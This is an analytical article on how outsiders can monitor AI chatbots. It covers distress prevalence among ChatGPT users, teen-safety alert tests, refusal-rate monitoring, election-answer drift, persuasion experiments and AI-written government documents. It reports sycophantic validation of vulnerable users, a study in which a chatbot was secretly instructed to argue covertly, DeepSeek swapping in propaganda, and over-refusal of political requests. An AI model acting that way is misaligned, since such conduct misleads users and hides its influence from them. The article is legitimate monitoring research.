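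However, the test scores probably exaggerate the improvement. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that the company built its new tests around cases that its existing models handled badly. Those models were bound to score low on such tests, and OpenAI cautions that the error rates don't represent ordinary use. The clinicians also disagreed fairly often about whether an answer was desirable. They agreed 71% to 77% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from coin-tossing.

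The most useful missing number is the share of answers in real use that were poor before the 65% fall. The fall could mean that poor answers went from 20% to 7%, or from 2% to 0.7%. More than a million people a week are in the suicide category, so the difference between those two cases could affect tens of thousands of people.

### From prevalence to cause

None of the three percentages measures harm that ChatGPT caused, since many of these people might be in distress without it. Platformer notes that nearly a quarter of Americans experience a mental illness each year, and that 12.6% of those aged 18 to 25 had serious thoughts of suicide in 2024. Because these figures cover a year and OpenAI's cover a week, comparing them directly would not show whether ChatGPT users are worse off than other people.

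Some mental health professionals told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that OpenAI may be understating the risk. They cited studies suggesting that 5% to 15% of people are prone to delusional thinking, and said these people are among the most vulnerable to constant validation. Those studies estimate how many people might be susceptible, so they don't contradict an estimate that 0.07% show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. But they suggest that counting only acute signs could miss people whom a chatbot is gradually making worse.

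The number of distressed users could also rise because ChatGPT had become better at helping them. If word spread that it responded kindly and referred people to good services, more people might confide in it. A chatbot that discouraged distressed people from using it would have a lower prevalence of distress among its users, but might help none of them.

### The OpenAI and MIT Media Lab studies

In March 2025, a month before the sycophantic update, OpenAI and researchers at the MIT Media Lab published two linked studies of ChatGPT's effects on its users. One analysed how people used ChatGPT, and the other was a randomised experiment.

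Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) ran 25 classifiers on more than three million conversations for the usage analysis in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*. The classifiers checked for signs such as loneliness, dependence, requests for support, or the chatbot calling someone "honey". No person read the conversations. The researchers focused on ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people talk with it aloud, and compared a random group of its users with "power users", who had been among the 1,000 heaviest users on at least one day. They also received 4,076 survey replies.

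Most people's conversations contained few emotional signs. Even among about 6,000 power users who mostly spoke English, most triggered a typical classifier rarely or never. A small group showed the same signs in more than half of their conversations. People who considered ChatGPT a friend triggered the classifiers more often, which suggests that the classifiers were detecting something real. But when someone's conversations became more emotional over the three months of the study, Phang and colleagues could not tell whether the cause was the model or an event in that person's life.

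The experiment addressed this problem by assigning people to different chatbots. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked participants to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally engaging voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked. That made nine groups, with about 109 people in each by the end. Questionnaires measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and compulsive or otherwise problematic use.

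The comparison between voice and text shows most clearly why random assignment is useful. In ordinary use, most of the emotional signs were three to ten times as common in voice conversations as in text. But when the researchers randomly assigned people to voice or text, voice did not clearly produce more emotional conversations, and by some measures text produced more. People who want an emotional conversation probably tend to choose voice, which would explain the difference in ordinary use.

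The effects on wellbeing are less clear. After adjusting for time spent with the chatbot, Fang and colleagues found that people assigned to voice were slightly less lonely and less dependent than those assigned to text. The estimated differences in loneliness were 0.03 and 0.04 on a scale from 1 to 4. These advantages faded with longer daily use.

Adjusting for time also partly undoes the randomisation, because the type of chatbot affected how long people talked. Text users averaged 4.4 minutes a day, and people with the engaging voice averaged 6.2. Someone who spent six minutes a day with text was therefore keener than most text users, but six minutes was typical for the engaging voice, so comparing the two means comparing different kinds of people. This may help explain why *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* describes the same experiment as finding no significant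 effect of the assigned conditions.

People who used ChatGPT more also ended up lonelier, more dependent and less sociable, but the researchers did not assign anyone to heavy use. The link with social contact is fairly weak. The correlation is −0.217, so time spent accounts for about 5% of the variation in how people's social lives changed. People who socialised less at the start also later used ChatGPT slightly more. Fang and colleagues adjusted for each person's starting point, but someone who lost a job or a partner during the month might both talk more to a chatbot and see fewer friends.

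The experiment also didn't include anyone who went without a chatbot. On average, participants became less lonely and socialised less, but the season or the holidays could have caused both changes. Zhao and colleagues later partly addressed this by studying what happened when people stopped using ChatGPT.

Only 981 of the 2,539 people recruited finished the study. If the reasons for leaving differed between groups, the people who remained in each group were no longer comparable. The participants were all adults in the United States, and 28 days may be too short for a lasting change to appear. The sample is also far too small to study the emergencies whose frequency OpenAI later estimated. At a rate of 0.07% a week, 981 users would include, on average, fewer than one person with signs of psychosis or mania in a given week.

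A much larger experiment could test whether a chatbot causes such crises. OpenAI already assigned users to different versions of GPT-4o to see which they preferred, and it could in principle count signs of distress in each group. Phang and colleagues argue that users should know about and agree to any experiment on their emotional wellbeing, which would slow recruitment and make the sample less representative. There is good reason to ask for consent, but requiring it for wellbeing experiments doesn't protect people from versions that a company tests only for popularity.

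The studies had little immediate effect on the product. According to a passage from the Times investigation quoted on the MIT Media Lab's website, safety researchers suggested encouraging people in very long sessions to take a break. Some colleagues thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough, and OpenAI adopted the idea only months later, after reports of severe harm. The critics were right about the study's limits, but a break reminder is easy to add, and OpenAI could have tested one on its own users.

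### Calls for updated figures and outside checks

When OpenAI released its estimates of users in distress, Platformer welcomed them and asked for new data within six months or a year to show whether changes to the model had made the problems less common. OpenAI said its methods would keep evolving, and that later measurements might not be directly comparable but would still help track its direction and progress.

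Four months later, OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) put ChatGPT's weekly users at more than 900 million and described new tests that simulate long conversations about mental health. It gave no new estimates of how many users were in distress. In a later post about GPT-5.5 Instant, OpenAI reported that safe responses had improved by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 52% in cases involving harm to others. These results measure the quality of the model's answers, and the number of users in distress could change independently of them.

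Applying the old percentages to the new number of users would put 1.35 million people in the suicide category, but this assumes that new users are just like the old ones. If instead the same 1.2 million people remained in distress while ChatGPT grew from 800 million users to a billion, the share would fall from 0.15% to 0.12% even though no one had gotten better.

OpenAI could keep its estimates comparable over time even if it changes its methods. Whenever it introduced a new classifier, it could run the old and new ones on the same sample and publish both results with their error rates. Readers could then tell how much of a change in the estimates came from the new classifier. Separate figures for new and long-standing users would help distinguish a change in users' distress from a change in who uses ChatGPT.

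Outsiders can already check some claims about ChatGPT's answers. In October 2025 the non-profit Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford found that GPT-5 was better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems. Nina Vasan, who directs the Stanford lab involved, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that GPT-5 still could not pick up harmful patterns over a long conversation. OpenAI said the company had made its safeguards in long conversations considerably more reliable. Experts can use test conversations to settle a dispute like this, but not to check the 0.07% estimate.

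### Teenagers: usage figures and a failed alert test

Both March 2025 studies excluded people who said they were under 18, and OpenAI's regularly published usage statistics exclude them too. In August 2026 the company launched a separate version of ChatGPT for teenagers. OpenAI automatically places people in this version if they give an age between 13 and 17 or if its software estimates that they are under 18, according to *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*.

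OpenAI published its first report on teenagers' use of ChatGPT on 7 October 2026. Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026) reports that teenagers average under 15 minutes a day and that fewer than 2% use it for more than three hours without stopping. The average is reassuring about typical use, but it can stay low while a small group is in serious trouble, and the MIT collaboration found emotional use concentrated in a small group. Two percent of a million teenage users would be 20,000 people. The figures also depend on the age estimates, since a 15-year-old mistaken for an adult would not be counted as a teenager.

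OpenAI also reported that nearly half of teenagers who saw a reminder to take a break stopped or paused within five minutes, and presented this as a sign that its measures work. The reminder appears after 90 minutes of use within three hours, according to NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Launches ‘ChatGPT for Teens’ With New Youth Safety Protections* (2026). Many people who have chatted that long are about to stop anyway. If 40% would have stopped in those five minutes without a reminder, the reminder made a difference for fewer than 10% of the teenagers who saw it. OpenAI could measure the effect by showing the reminder to a random half of eligible teenagers.

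On the same day, Common Sense Media released an outside test with a much less favourable result. Its Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* used more than 4,000 prompts, before and after the launch, and rated ChatGPT an "Unacceptable Risk" for anyone under 18. Some protections worked, such as refusing explicit sexual roleplay. But when testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's account, the parent received no alert.

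OpenAI replied that the alerts can take several hours to become active after a parent links an account, and that most of the tests may have finished before then. 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Reuters, also gives Common Sense Media's answer that some accounts had been linked for long enough and none produced a timely alert. Only accounts with several weeks of sensitive conversations eventually produced any. Both sides should have records of when the accounts were linked, and publishing them could resolve much of this disagreement. Even if OpenAI is right, a parent who links an account during a crisis may receive no alerts for the first few hours. The test cannot show how often alerts fail for real families, because the testers used only their own accounts.

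### Paying for outside research

OpenAI is also funding outside studies of teenagers. According to SmarterArticles' blog post *The Experiment Already Running* (2026), the company offered $5 million for research on how generative AI affects people aged 13 to 17, with up to $1 million per project. Applications opened on 8 September 2026, and OpenAI promised decisions by 13 November. One selection criterion was whether a project could produce trustworthy findings even if they were unfavourable to AI companies.

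On 12 November, OpenAI's *Supporting research on AI and children's safety* announced another $2 million for an international research network. Some of the work will develop shared tools for measuring AI's risks and benefits for children. The research teams will control their conclusions and publish negative or inconclusive results, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges $2 million for research on AI and child safety*.

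These conditions address the worry that a company might suppress bad news. But the company still influences which projects get money, and researchers may hope for another grant. The funding also came too late to measure teenagers' wellbeing before the teen version launched. SmarterArticles notes that OpenAI began releasing it three weeks before applications opened and planned to reach the last country, Australia, on the day they opened. If OpenAI had recruited researchers earlier, they could have compared teenagers in countries that already had the new version with teenagers in countries still waiting for it.

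Funding also isn't the same as access to the company's records, which researchers would need to find out whether alerts reach parents in time.

### The people who read the chats

People read some conversations as part of OpenAI's safety work, although its large statistical studies avoid this. In August 2025 the company disclosed that a "small team" reviews conversations in which users seem to be planning to hurt others. The team can ban accounts, and OpenAI may contact the police about an imminent threat of serious physical harm, according to the Futurism report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Is Scanning Users' ChatGPT Conversations and Reporting Content To Police*.

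Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a later stage of this work, in which a tiny group has to deal with millions of ChatGPT messages and cannot keep up with the disturbing ones. If this account is right, even an accurate classifier doesn't ensure that anyone will respond in time to a crisis it detects.

It also limits what the public can learn from the reviewers' caseload. A team that can read 1,000 conversations a day will report about 1,000 whether 2,000 or 20,000 are waiting. The backlog's size and the typical delay before someone reads a flagged conversation would be more informative, and OpenAI could publish both without revealing anything a user wrote.

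## Tracking what chatbots say about politics and whether it changes minds

Outsiders can record what ChatGPT says about subjects such as abortion or immigration by monitoring its answers over time, though they cannot count how many people tell it that they are in distress. Metaxa and Engler (2026) point out in *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information* that researchers have to collect these answers at the time, because they cannot put new questions to last year's chatbot later.

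### How AI Watchman works

Metaxa helped build AI Watchman, a system that repeatedly tests which social and political topics language models refuse to handle. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) describes the test material, which covers 401 topics from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, and 20 that Chinese internet censors often target. The researchers matched these 421 topics to 3,121 Wikipedia pages. Because the pages are encyclopaedic in tone, refusals should mostly be due to their subject. The system always uses the same version of each page, so later edits cannot affect the results.

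Each prompt consists of the words "repeat after me:" followed by the text of a page. Few people ask a chatbot to do this, but the method lets the testers control exactly what the answer should contain. The drawback is that a chatbot can refuse to repeat a page without withholding the information in it. When GPT-5 declined to repeat the page "Ethnic stereotype", it offered a neutral summary, which many users would have preferred.

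In 2025 the system tested OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 in English, and a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek in English and Chinese. Each round of testing took about ten days, so the models received the prompts every two weeks. Only OpenAI's moderation filter, a separate program that checks text for violence and other prohibited content, ran weekly. By August 2026 Metaxa and Engler described the whole system as weekly.

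To detect refusals, the researchers read each model's first round of answers and listed the phrases that marked a refusal, such as "I can't repeat". A program searches later answers for these phrases and for the error codes that some models return. Many of GPT-4.1's refusals gave the length of the text as the reason, so from 15 August 2025 the system retried those prompts with only the first 19,000 characters and counted a refusal if the model still refused. This explanation was doubtful, because GPT-4.1 gave it for the page on the persecution of Uyghurs in China but by early September had repeated longer pages more than 380 times.

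A phrase list is easy to apply and check, but it misses refusals that don't use the listed phrases. When the researchers asked DeepSeek to repeat a text about Taiwan, it produced a different one, which called Taiwan an "inalienable part of China". The system doesn't count answers like this as refusals. This affects comparisons between models, because newer ones increasingly summarise or redact a text instead of openly declining. GPT-5 refused 1.2% of pages and GPT-4.1 refused 3.9%, but part of the difference may be that GPT-5 withholds text in ways the system doesn't count.

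Some differences are too large for this to explain. DeepSeek refused about 31% of the pages on topics that are sensitive in China, compared with 0.4% for GPT-5.

### Telling a change from chance

Changes over time are harder to establish. Between 18 August and 1 September 2025, GPT-4.1's refusal rate for pages about Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%. In the week of 2 September, GPT-5's refusal rate for pages about abortion rose from 0% to 20%. The timing suggests a possible link to current events, since the war in Gaza was in the news and the Texas legislature was passing a bill against abortion medication.

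However, these percentages are based on very few pages. Each topic has at most ten, so the rise for Israel involved no more than four pages. The rise for abortion involved two, "History of abortion" and "Medical abortion". Metaxa and Engler report that GPT-5's rate was back to normal a week later.

Language models' output is partly random, and AI Watchman sent each prompt only once per round. A model can therefore refuse a borderline page in one round and repeat it in the next even if the model hasn't changed. GPT-4.1 did this with 173 pages. As a rough guide, if GPT-5 refused every page at random with a probability of 1.2%, its average rate, the chance of at least two refusals among a topic's ten pages would be about 0.6%. With 421 topics, two or three would reach that level by luck in a typical round, and people would pay most attention to any that were in the news.

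When GPT-4.1's refusals on abortion also rose, Dai and colleagues sent it four of the prompts another 100 times each.

| Page | Result in the regular rounds | Explicit refusals in 100 repeats |
|---|---|---|
| History of abortion | Refused | 100 |
| Abortion | Newly refused | 88 |
| Anti-abortion movements | Not refused | 75 |
| Skilled worker (for comparison) | Not refused | 0 |

The repeats confirm that GPT-4.1 was refusing abortion pages at that point, and Dai and colleagues conclude that its refusals had probably increased. But a single attempt can be misleading. The regular rounds had recorded no refusal for the third page, which the model refused three times out of four in the repeats. GPT-4.1 might also have been refusing the "Abortion" page 88% of the time all along, and there are no repeats from before the rise to rule that out. The repeats also provide no evidence about GPT-5.

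Metaxa and Engler now recommend sending each prompt 15 to 25 times. Suppose a model refuses a page in 2 of 20 attempts one week and 12 of 20 the next. If its underlying refusal rate were unchanged, a gap that large would occur only about twice in 1,000 comparisons. A rise from 8 to 12 would be much weaker evidence of a change, because chance alone produces a gap that large about a third of the time.

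One round of prompts cost $150 to $210 for GPT-5, so repeating the full set 20 times would cost $3,000 to $4,200. Monitors could save money by repeating only the prompts on sensitive topics, provided they chose those topics before any change appeared.

Even a proven rise would not reveal its cause. OpenAI announced no policy change on either subject. GPT-5 and the moderation filter did not become more restrictive about Israel when GPT-4.1 did, which counts against a company-wide policy, although OpenAI could have been testing one on a single model. GPT-5's stated reason for refusing an abortion page was "detailed medical instructions or dosages", so an update meant to stop dangerous medical advice could have caused such refusals by accident. But models' explanations for their own refusals are unreliable, so this is only a possibility. OpenAI's records of what it changed and when could settle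 the matter.

### What a test account misses

Metaxa and Engler list four reasons why language models are hard to study from outside: they are dynamic, ephemeral, embedded and personalised.

Models' answers vary with chance, with unannounced updates and with what they find on the web. The answers are also short-lived. For example, the AI-written summary above Google results disappears when the user closes the page. A monitor that checks every two weeks could miss a change that lasted three days, even the last three before an election.

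Models are also embedded in products that add filters, search tools and hidden instructions. AI Watchman queries the models through an API, a connection meant for software developers, rather than through the ChatGPT app. It approximates the app by counting a page as refused if either the model or the moderation filter rejects it. This is a sensible estimate, but only OpenAI knows how closely it matches what users see.

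Personalisation is the most serious of the four problems for anyone studying political influence. ChatGPT gained a memory feature in 2024, and most of its competitors followed. A woman who has spent a year telling a chatbot about her church and her job at a clinic may get a different answer about abortion than a new user would. Sending the question a thousand times from an empty account would give a precise estimate only of the answers new users get.

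Testers could create accounts with invented histories and change one detail at a time, but they would have to guess which details matter. Volunteers could instead submit the same question from their own accounts. That would capture real personalisation, though only for the kind of people who volunteer.

### Four months of questions about the 2024 election

In *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) tested a simple form of personalisation during the 2024 US presidential election. They wrote 573 questions and asked each in 22 ways, sometimes adding a statement such as "I am a Democrat" or "I am Hispanic", for a total of 12,606 prompts. They sent most of these to 12 models almost every day from 23 July to 12 November. Every model they analysed was sensitive to what users said about themselves. Google's Gemini models were the most sensitive,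 followed by Claude and then OpenAI's GPT models.

The researchers also tried to separate changes in the models from changes in the world. They asked some questions whose answers the campaign shouldn't affect, such as how the electoral process works, and others whose answers could change, such as how a state would vote. Eight of the models had no internet access, so their answers could not reflect new events unless the company updated them. To compare thousands of free-text answers, the researchers converted each into an embedding, as Clio does with its summaries, and measured its distance from the model's average answer to that question.

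This method clearly detected a known update. GPT-4o's answers shifted on 2 October, when OpenAI replaced the version behind that name. Several Claude and GPT models also shifted on 3 September, and Cen and colleagues found no explanation. It would be odd for two competing companies to change their models on the same day, and the researchers switched to a different Perplexity model that day, so they may have altered something else in their own software. A downloaded open model would have been a useful control, because its weights stay the same. If its answers had also shifted, the cause would almost certainly have been the testing set-up.

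The September shift was also slight. When asked to predict the vote by gender, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had typically begun by saying that an accurate prediction was impossible. Afterwards, it typically apologised before saying much the same thing. A monitoring system can detect such a change with great confidence even though it would not affect any voter.

Cen and colleagues wanted to test the chatbots themselves, but message limits made asking 12,000 questions impractical. They would also have needed new accounts every day to stop earlier chats from influencing later ones. Even without the chatbots, the study cost more than $33,000, not counting research credits from OpenAI and Google.

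### Requests to criticise governments

The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) compares how models treat different governments. The Board reviews Meta's decisions about content on its platforms, and Meta pays for it through an independent trust. In March 2026 it tested ten models from six companies, including Meta. It asked them to write a protest flyer and a satirical limerick, to give three yes-or-no opinions, and to justify or satirise violence. The requests covered five places that actively punish criticism of the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that don't (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US). In each place there were four targets, such as the national leader and the government as a whole, and the Board made every request five times:

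10 models × 7 requests × 10 places × 4 targets × 5 repeats = 14,000

After technical failures, 13,524 responses remained. The models refused 34% of requests for flyers and limericks about the restrictive places and 14% of those about the permissive ones. Refusal rates for opinions and for violent material did not differ significantly between the two groups of places.

Classifier errors cannot explain the gap. The Board's classifiers agreed with human reviewers on 97% of a separate sample of 390 responses. Correcting for the error rates in that sample would only change the two figures to about 33% and 12%.

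The choice of places is a bigger source of uncertainty, because the thousands of responses cover only ten places. Taiwan, which strongly protects free speech, had the fifth-highest refusal rate, above one of the restrictive places. This suggests that some models avoid subjects sensitive to China, whatever the local law. The results for individual models are also less reliable than the totals. The report states that Gemini 3 Flash refused no requests for critical material, but one of its tables gives that model a 25% refusal rate for Taiwan.

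The Associated Press' *AI chatbots are at risk of spreading government restrictions on online speech* (2026) reports that Claude wrote flyers criticising Donald Trump and King Charles, but not the king of Thailand, the crown prince of Saudi Arabia or China's leader. Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes said that it could not criticise any political leader, even though it wrote flyers criticising Trump. The AI companies the Associated Press contacted did not immediately reply.

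The Board worries that restrictive governments are in effect censoring people in free countries, and gives the example of demonstrators in Brisbane who want a flyer about China. It sent its requests from Australia, but the prompts didn't say so. The flyer prompt began "There is a protest in" and named the place, so a model could reasonably infer that the user was in Bangkok or Riyadh, where handing out such a flyer might lead to prison. Consistent with this, the models refused flyers more often than limericks. When they advised against protesting, 57% of their explanations mentioned risk for the restrictive places, compared with 12% for the permissive ones. A test that stated the user's location would help distinguish concern for the user's safety from censorship.

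The Board acknowledges it cannot determine the cause. It wants companies to disclose government requests that affect their models' output, as some social media companies already do for requests about posts. These disclosures would help outsiders interpret a sudden rise in refusals, but they would not reveal biases a model had absorbed from its training data.

### Chatbots that openly try to persuade

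None of these tests shows whether a chatbot's answers change anyone's mind. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks*, divide persuasion into two steps: people have to receive a message and then accept it. As a formula:

average effect = share of people who receive the message × average effect on those people

Most experiments measure only the second step, because they pay people to have the conversation.

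*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human, and rated it again. Compared with a chat about a neutral subject, a conversation with an ordinary person raised agreement by 4.7 points. Professional canvassers raised it by 6.9 points, elite debaters by 8.3, and AI models by about 13. The debaters had chosen the issues and prepared for about eight hours.

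The chatbots' advantage over human debaters seems to come from how much information they provide. They wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When limited to human length and speed, the chatbots did no better than debaters who had trained against them. Conversations with more factual claims were more persuasive, whether or not the claims were accurate, and participants were poor at noticing false ones. Monitors therefore can't rely on users to report inaccurate political answers.

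In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and professional fundraisers raised it by 7. But when the researchers contacted participants again, typically ten months after the policy conversations, AI's effect in those conversations had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect on donations was undetectable after four and a half months.

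Persuasiveness also varies between models. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models on 19,145 people. The models outperformed standard campaign advertisements. Claude models were the most persuasive, so a result for one company's model may not apply to another's.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and other unrelated subjects, and users noticed at once. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested whether a subtler attempt would work. They built their own chatbot, with web search and a choice of models from DeepSeek and Anthropic, and recruited registered voters in three US states. They randomly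 assigned 3,160 people to three groups after four weeks of ordinary use. The MIT Media Lab had used a similar method to study emotional use.

One group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income (UBI), a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot. At the end of the eight weeks, one of those two groups also had a single, openly persuasive conversation about UBI.

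| | Covert argument over eight weeks | One openly persuasive conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in attitude (standard deviations) | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift in support for $1,500 a month (percentage points) | 1 | 21 |
| 95% confidence interval for that support (percentage points) | −1.6 to 3.7 | 16.9 to 24.9 |

A shift of 0.034 standard deviations is very small compared with how much people's attitudes vary. The 21 points measure how many people moved into support, while Hackenburg and colleagues' 13 points measure how far people moved along a scale, so the two figures are not comparable. On Velez and colleagues' five-point scale, the open conversation moved people by 0.49, or about 12% of the distance from one end to the other. The two studies therefore found very similar effects from one persuasive conversation.

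The covert version had less effect partly because many people never encountered it. UBI came up in about 3.4% of the group's conversations. After five weeks, only a third of the group had seen it mentioned, so the researchers added suggested topics and an economic news story to the app. Even then, 40% never saw UBI mentioned.

The formula shows how much this explains. Being in the covert group raised the share of people who received at least one of the intended arguments by 51 percentage points. Dividing the average effect by that share gives the effect on those people:

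0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07

This is still only about a fifth of the open conversation's effect. A likely reason is that the covert mentions were brief, with a median of 54 words about UBI per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. People whose earlier chats offered more openings received more than twice as many covert arguments but were no more persuaded.

Timing may account for some of the rest. Velez and colleagues measured the open conversation's effect immediately, while the effects of most covert arguments had days or weeks to fade. Among people whose chats had offered an opening to bring up UBI within a day of the final survey, the covert effect was 0.099, about three times the overall figure. This is weak evidence, because these people may have differed from the others in other ways. In a separate test on the same app, an argument in favour of social media lost about 40% of its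 effect in three weeks. Surveying the open-conversation group again a few weeks later would have made the comparison fairer.

### Small effects and close elections

A 1-point shift can matter if it affects enough people. In a referendum with 10 million voters, 3 million might use a chatbot that covertly favours one side. If 1% of those users switched to that side, 30,000 votes would move and the margin would change by 60,000, or 0.6 percentage points. That would decide only a very close referendum. If 3.7% switched, the top of the confidence interval, the margin would change by 2.2 percentage points.

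This calculation may overstate the danger. Velez and colleagues chose UBI because few Americans have firm views on it, and they expect smaller effects on polarised issues or in prominent elections. Their chatbot also argued against each user's existing view. If a company's chatbot favoured one side instead, many of its users would already agree with it.

On the other hand, the researchers deliberately kept their instructions to the models restrained and did not train them to be more persuasive. They tested one issue for eight weeks, whereas a real chatbot could give slanted answers on many subjects for years. Participants also knew that they were in a study and might encounter persuasive messages, which may have made them wary. But the researchers paid them to have at least ten conversations a week, so the chatbot may have had more chances to persuade them than usual.

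People also sometimes raise politics themselves, so a chatbot does not have to steer the conversation there. Velez and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis which found that in late September 2026, about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01% included a request for a voting recommendation. Metaxa and Engler cite a poll in which 39% of US voters said they were likely to use chatbots to learn about candidates or elections. These findings are compatible, since someone who has 200 conversations a year, one of them about an election, would fit both. That one conversation could be long, full of information and close to polling day, much like the open conversations in the experiments. Velez and colleagues expect people who raise politics to be highly engaged and hard to persuade, but someone who asks a chatbot for a voting recommendation may well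 be undecided.

### What to monitor

Outsiders would find it very hard to monitor small effects by measuring opinions. The experiment by Velez and colleagues had 2,566 people in its main comparison, too few to distinguish a 1-point shift in support from zero. Reliably detecting a shift of that size with the same design would take about 37,000 people. A large provider could run such an experiment on its own users, but few universities could.

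Complaints from users are unlikely to reveal covert persuasion either, because an individual user can't compare their experience with a control group's. The covert group rated the chatbot as slightly more biased than the control group did, and was a little less willing to recommend it or keep using it. Velez and colleagues argue that companies that persuade covertly therefore risk losing customers. But the differences were only about an eighth of a standard deviation, and people in the covert group had used the chatbot about as much as everyone else.

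Velez and colleagues suggest checking the chatbot's answers, because covert persuasion has to appear there. Systems like AI Watchman could be most useful for this, including to regulators who enforce the EU's rules on election risks. These systems would need to check more than refusals, since the covert chatbot answered normally and added an argument. They would also need many conversations on suitable subjects. If a chatbot raised UBI in 3.4% of conversations, an auditor would need about 87 typical conversations for a 95% chance of seeing at least one mention, and more to show that the chatbot was raising the subject unusually often.

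Personalisation would make this even harder. The experimental chatbot argued for UBI with opponents, against it with supporters, and for a randomly assigned side with people who had no preference. An auditor using empty test accounts could see roughly equal numbers of arguments for each side and conclude that the chatbot was balanced.

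## Finding traces of AI in government documents and company reports

The wording of an institution's published documents provides some evidence of whether it uses chatbots' answers. Testing the chatbots doesn't show this. Official accounts of AI use are incomplete. US federal agencies have to publish inventories of how they use AI, but the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies are exempt, and audits have found errors and omissions in the published inventories.

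### Ten government sources

For the pilot study *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive*, presented in July 2026, Atkinson and O'Bryan (2026) collected 3,068 documents from six Chinese and four American sources. They took up to 100 documents per source from each of 2021, 2024, 2025 and the first four months of 2026. For the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, and three sections of the Chinese government's website, they kept only documents that mention AI or related terms.

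Pangram, a commercial detector, split every document into passages, classified each one, and returned the share of the text it labeled AI-generated. A source's score is the average of these shares across its documents. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so anything Pangram flagged in the 2021 documents is almost certainly a mistake.

| Source | 2021 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 95% interval, 2026 | Documents, 2026 |
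|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *PLA Daily*, the Chinese army's newspaper (commentary) | 0% | 1% | 16% | 14% | 9–21% | 100 |
| Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator | 1% | 2% | 7% | 13% | 7–19% | 100 |
| China's Ministry of Science and Technology | 0% | 3% | 4% | 11% | 2–21% | 42 |
| *Military Review*, a US Army journal | 0% | 1% | 4% | 10% | 4–17% | 35 |
| DARPA, the US defence research agency (news) | 0% | 0% | 4% | 8% | 0–20% | 13 |
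| US Federal Register | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1% | 0–3% | 86 |
| China's State Council (policy documents) | 0% | 0% | 1% | 1% | 0–2% | 19 |
| Chinese government website (policy commentary) | 0% | 0% | 2% | 1% | 0–2% | 100 |
| Chinese ministries (policy documents) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0–1% | 65 |
| White House science office (OSTP) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0–0% | 5 |

In 2026 only the first four sources have intervals that exclude zero. A score of 13% could mean that AI wrote about an eighth of every document or that it wrote about one in eight documents entirely. The study's appendix includes examples that Pangram classified as entirely AI-written and others in which it detected no AI-written text.

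In both the United States and China, AI seems to write essays, news and briefings more than formal rules. Atkinson and O'Bryan note that signs of AI writing in American documents are strongest in publications far from policymaking, whereas two of the highest Chinese scores belong to bodies that make policy. This contrast is weaker than it looks because the Chinese internet regulator's sample mixes rules with news and commentary. The appendix's example of a fully AI-written text from the regulator is an essay praising a new policy. Documents from the State Council, China's cabinet, score only 1%.

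The 2021 baseline is a good check on false positives, since it covers the same sources in the same languages. It doesn't measure how much AI text Pangram misses, and Atkinson and O'Bryan report Pangram's scores without correcting for this. There is also little independent evidence of how well Pangram works in Chinese. Pangram helped fund the study.

Collecting the documents can also introduce errors. Atkinson and O'Bryan had Claude inspect a sample of 200 documents. Seven had no real content, and most of those only linked to a PDF. They then found 29 such pages in the full collection and replaced 28 with the text of the PDF. They also removed many website menus, but the *Military Review* examples still begin with one, which may slightly lower that journal's score.

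The estimate of zero for the White House science office is based on only five documents. Its confidence interval has no width because the researchers calculated it by repeatedly redrawing documents from the sample, and redrawing from five zeros always gives zero. But even if 45% of the office's releases contained AI text, a random sample of five would include none of them about one time in 20.

Parliaments show a similar rise. Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts*, trained a detector on older British and Swedish texts and AI-written versions of them. It adds up weights for words and word pairs, so anyone can see why it flagged a text. The share of British written statements it flagged rose from 0.1% in 2021 to 2.1% in early 2026, and the share of Swedish motions rose from 0.03% in the 2021–22 session to 6.5% in 2025–26.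 The researchers also searched for the names of AI tools and found no text that disclosed using one, although the Inter-Parliamentary Union recommends labelling such documents.

### Estimating a share without judging any document

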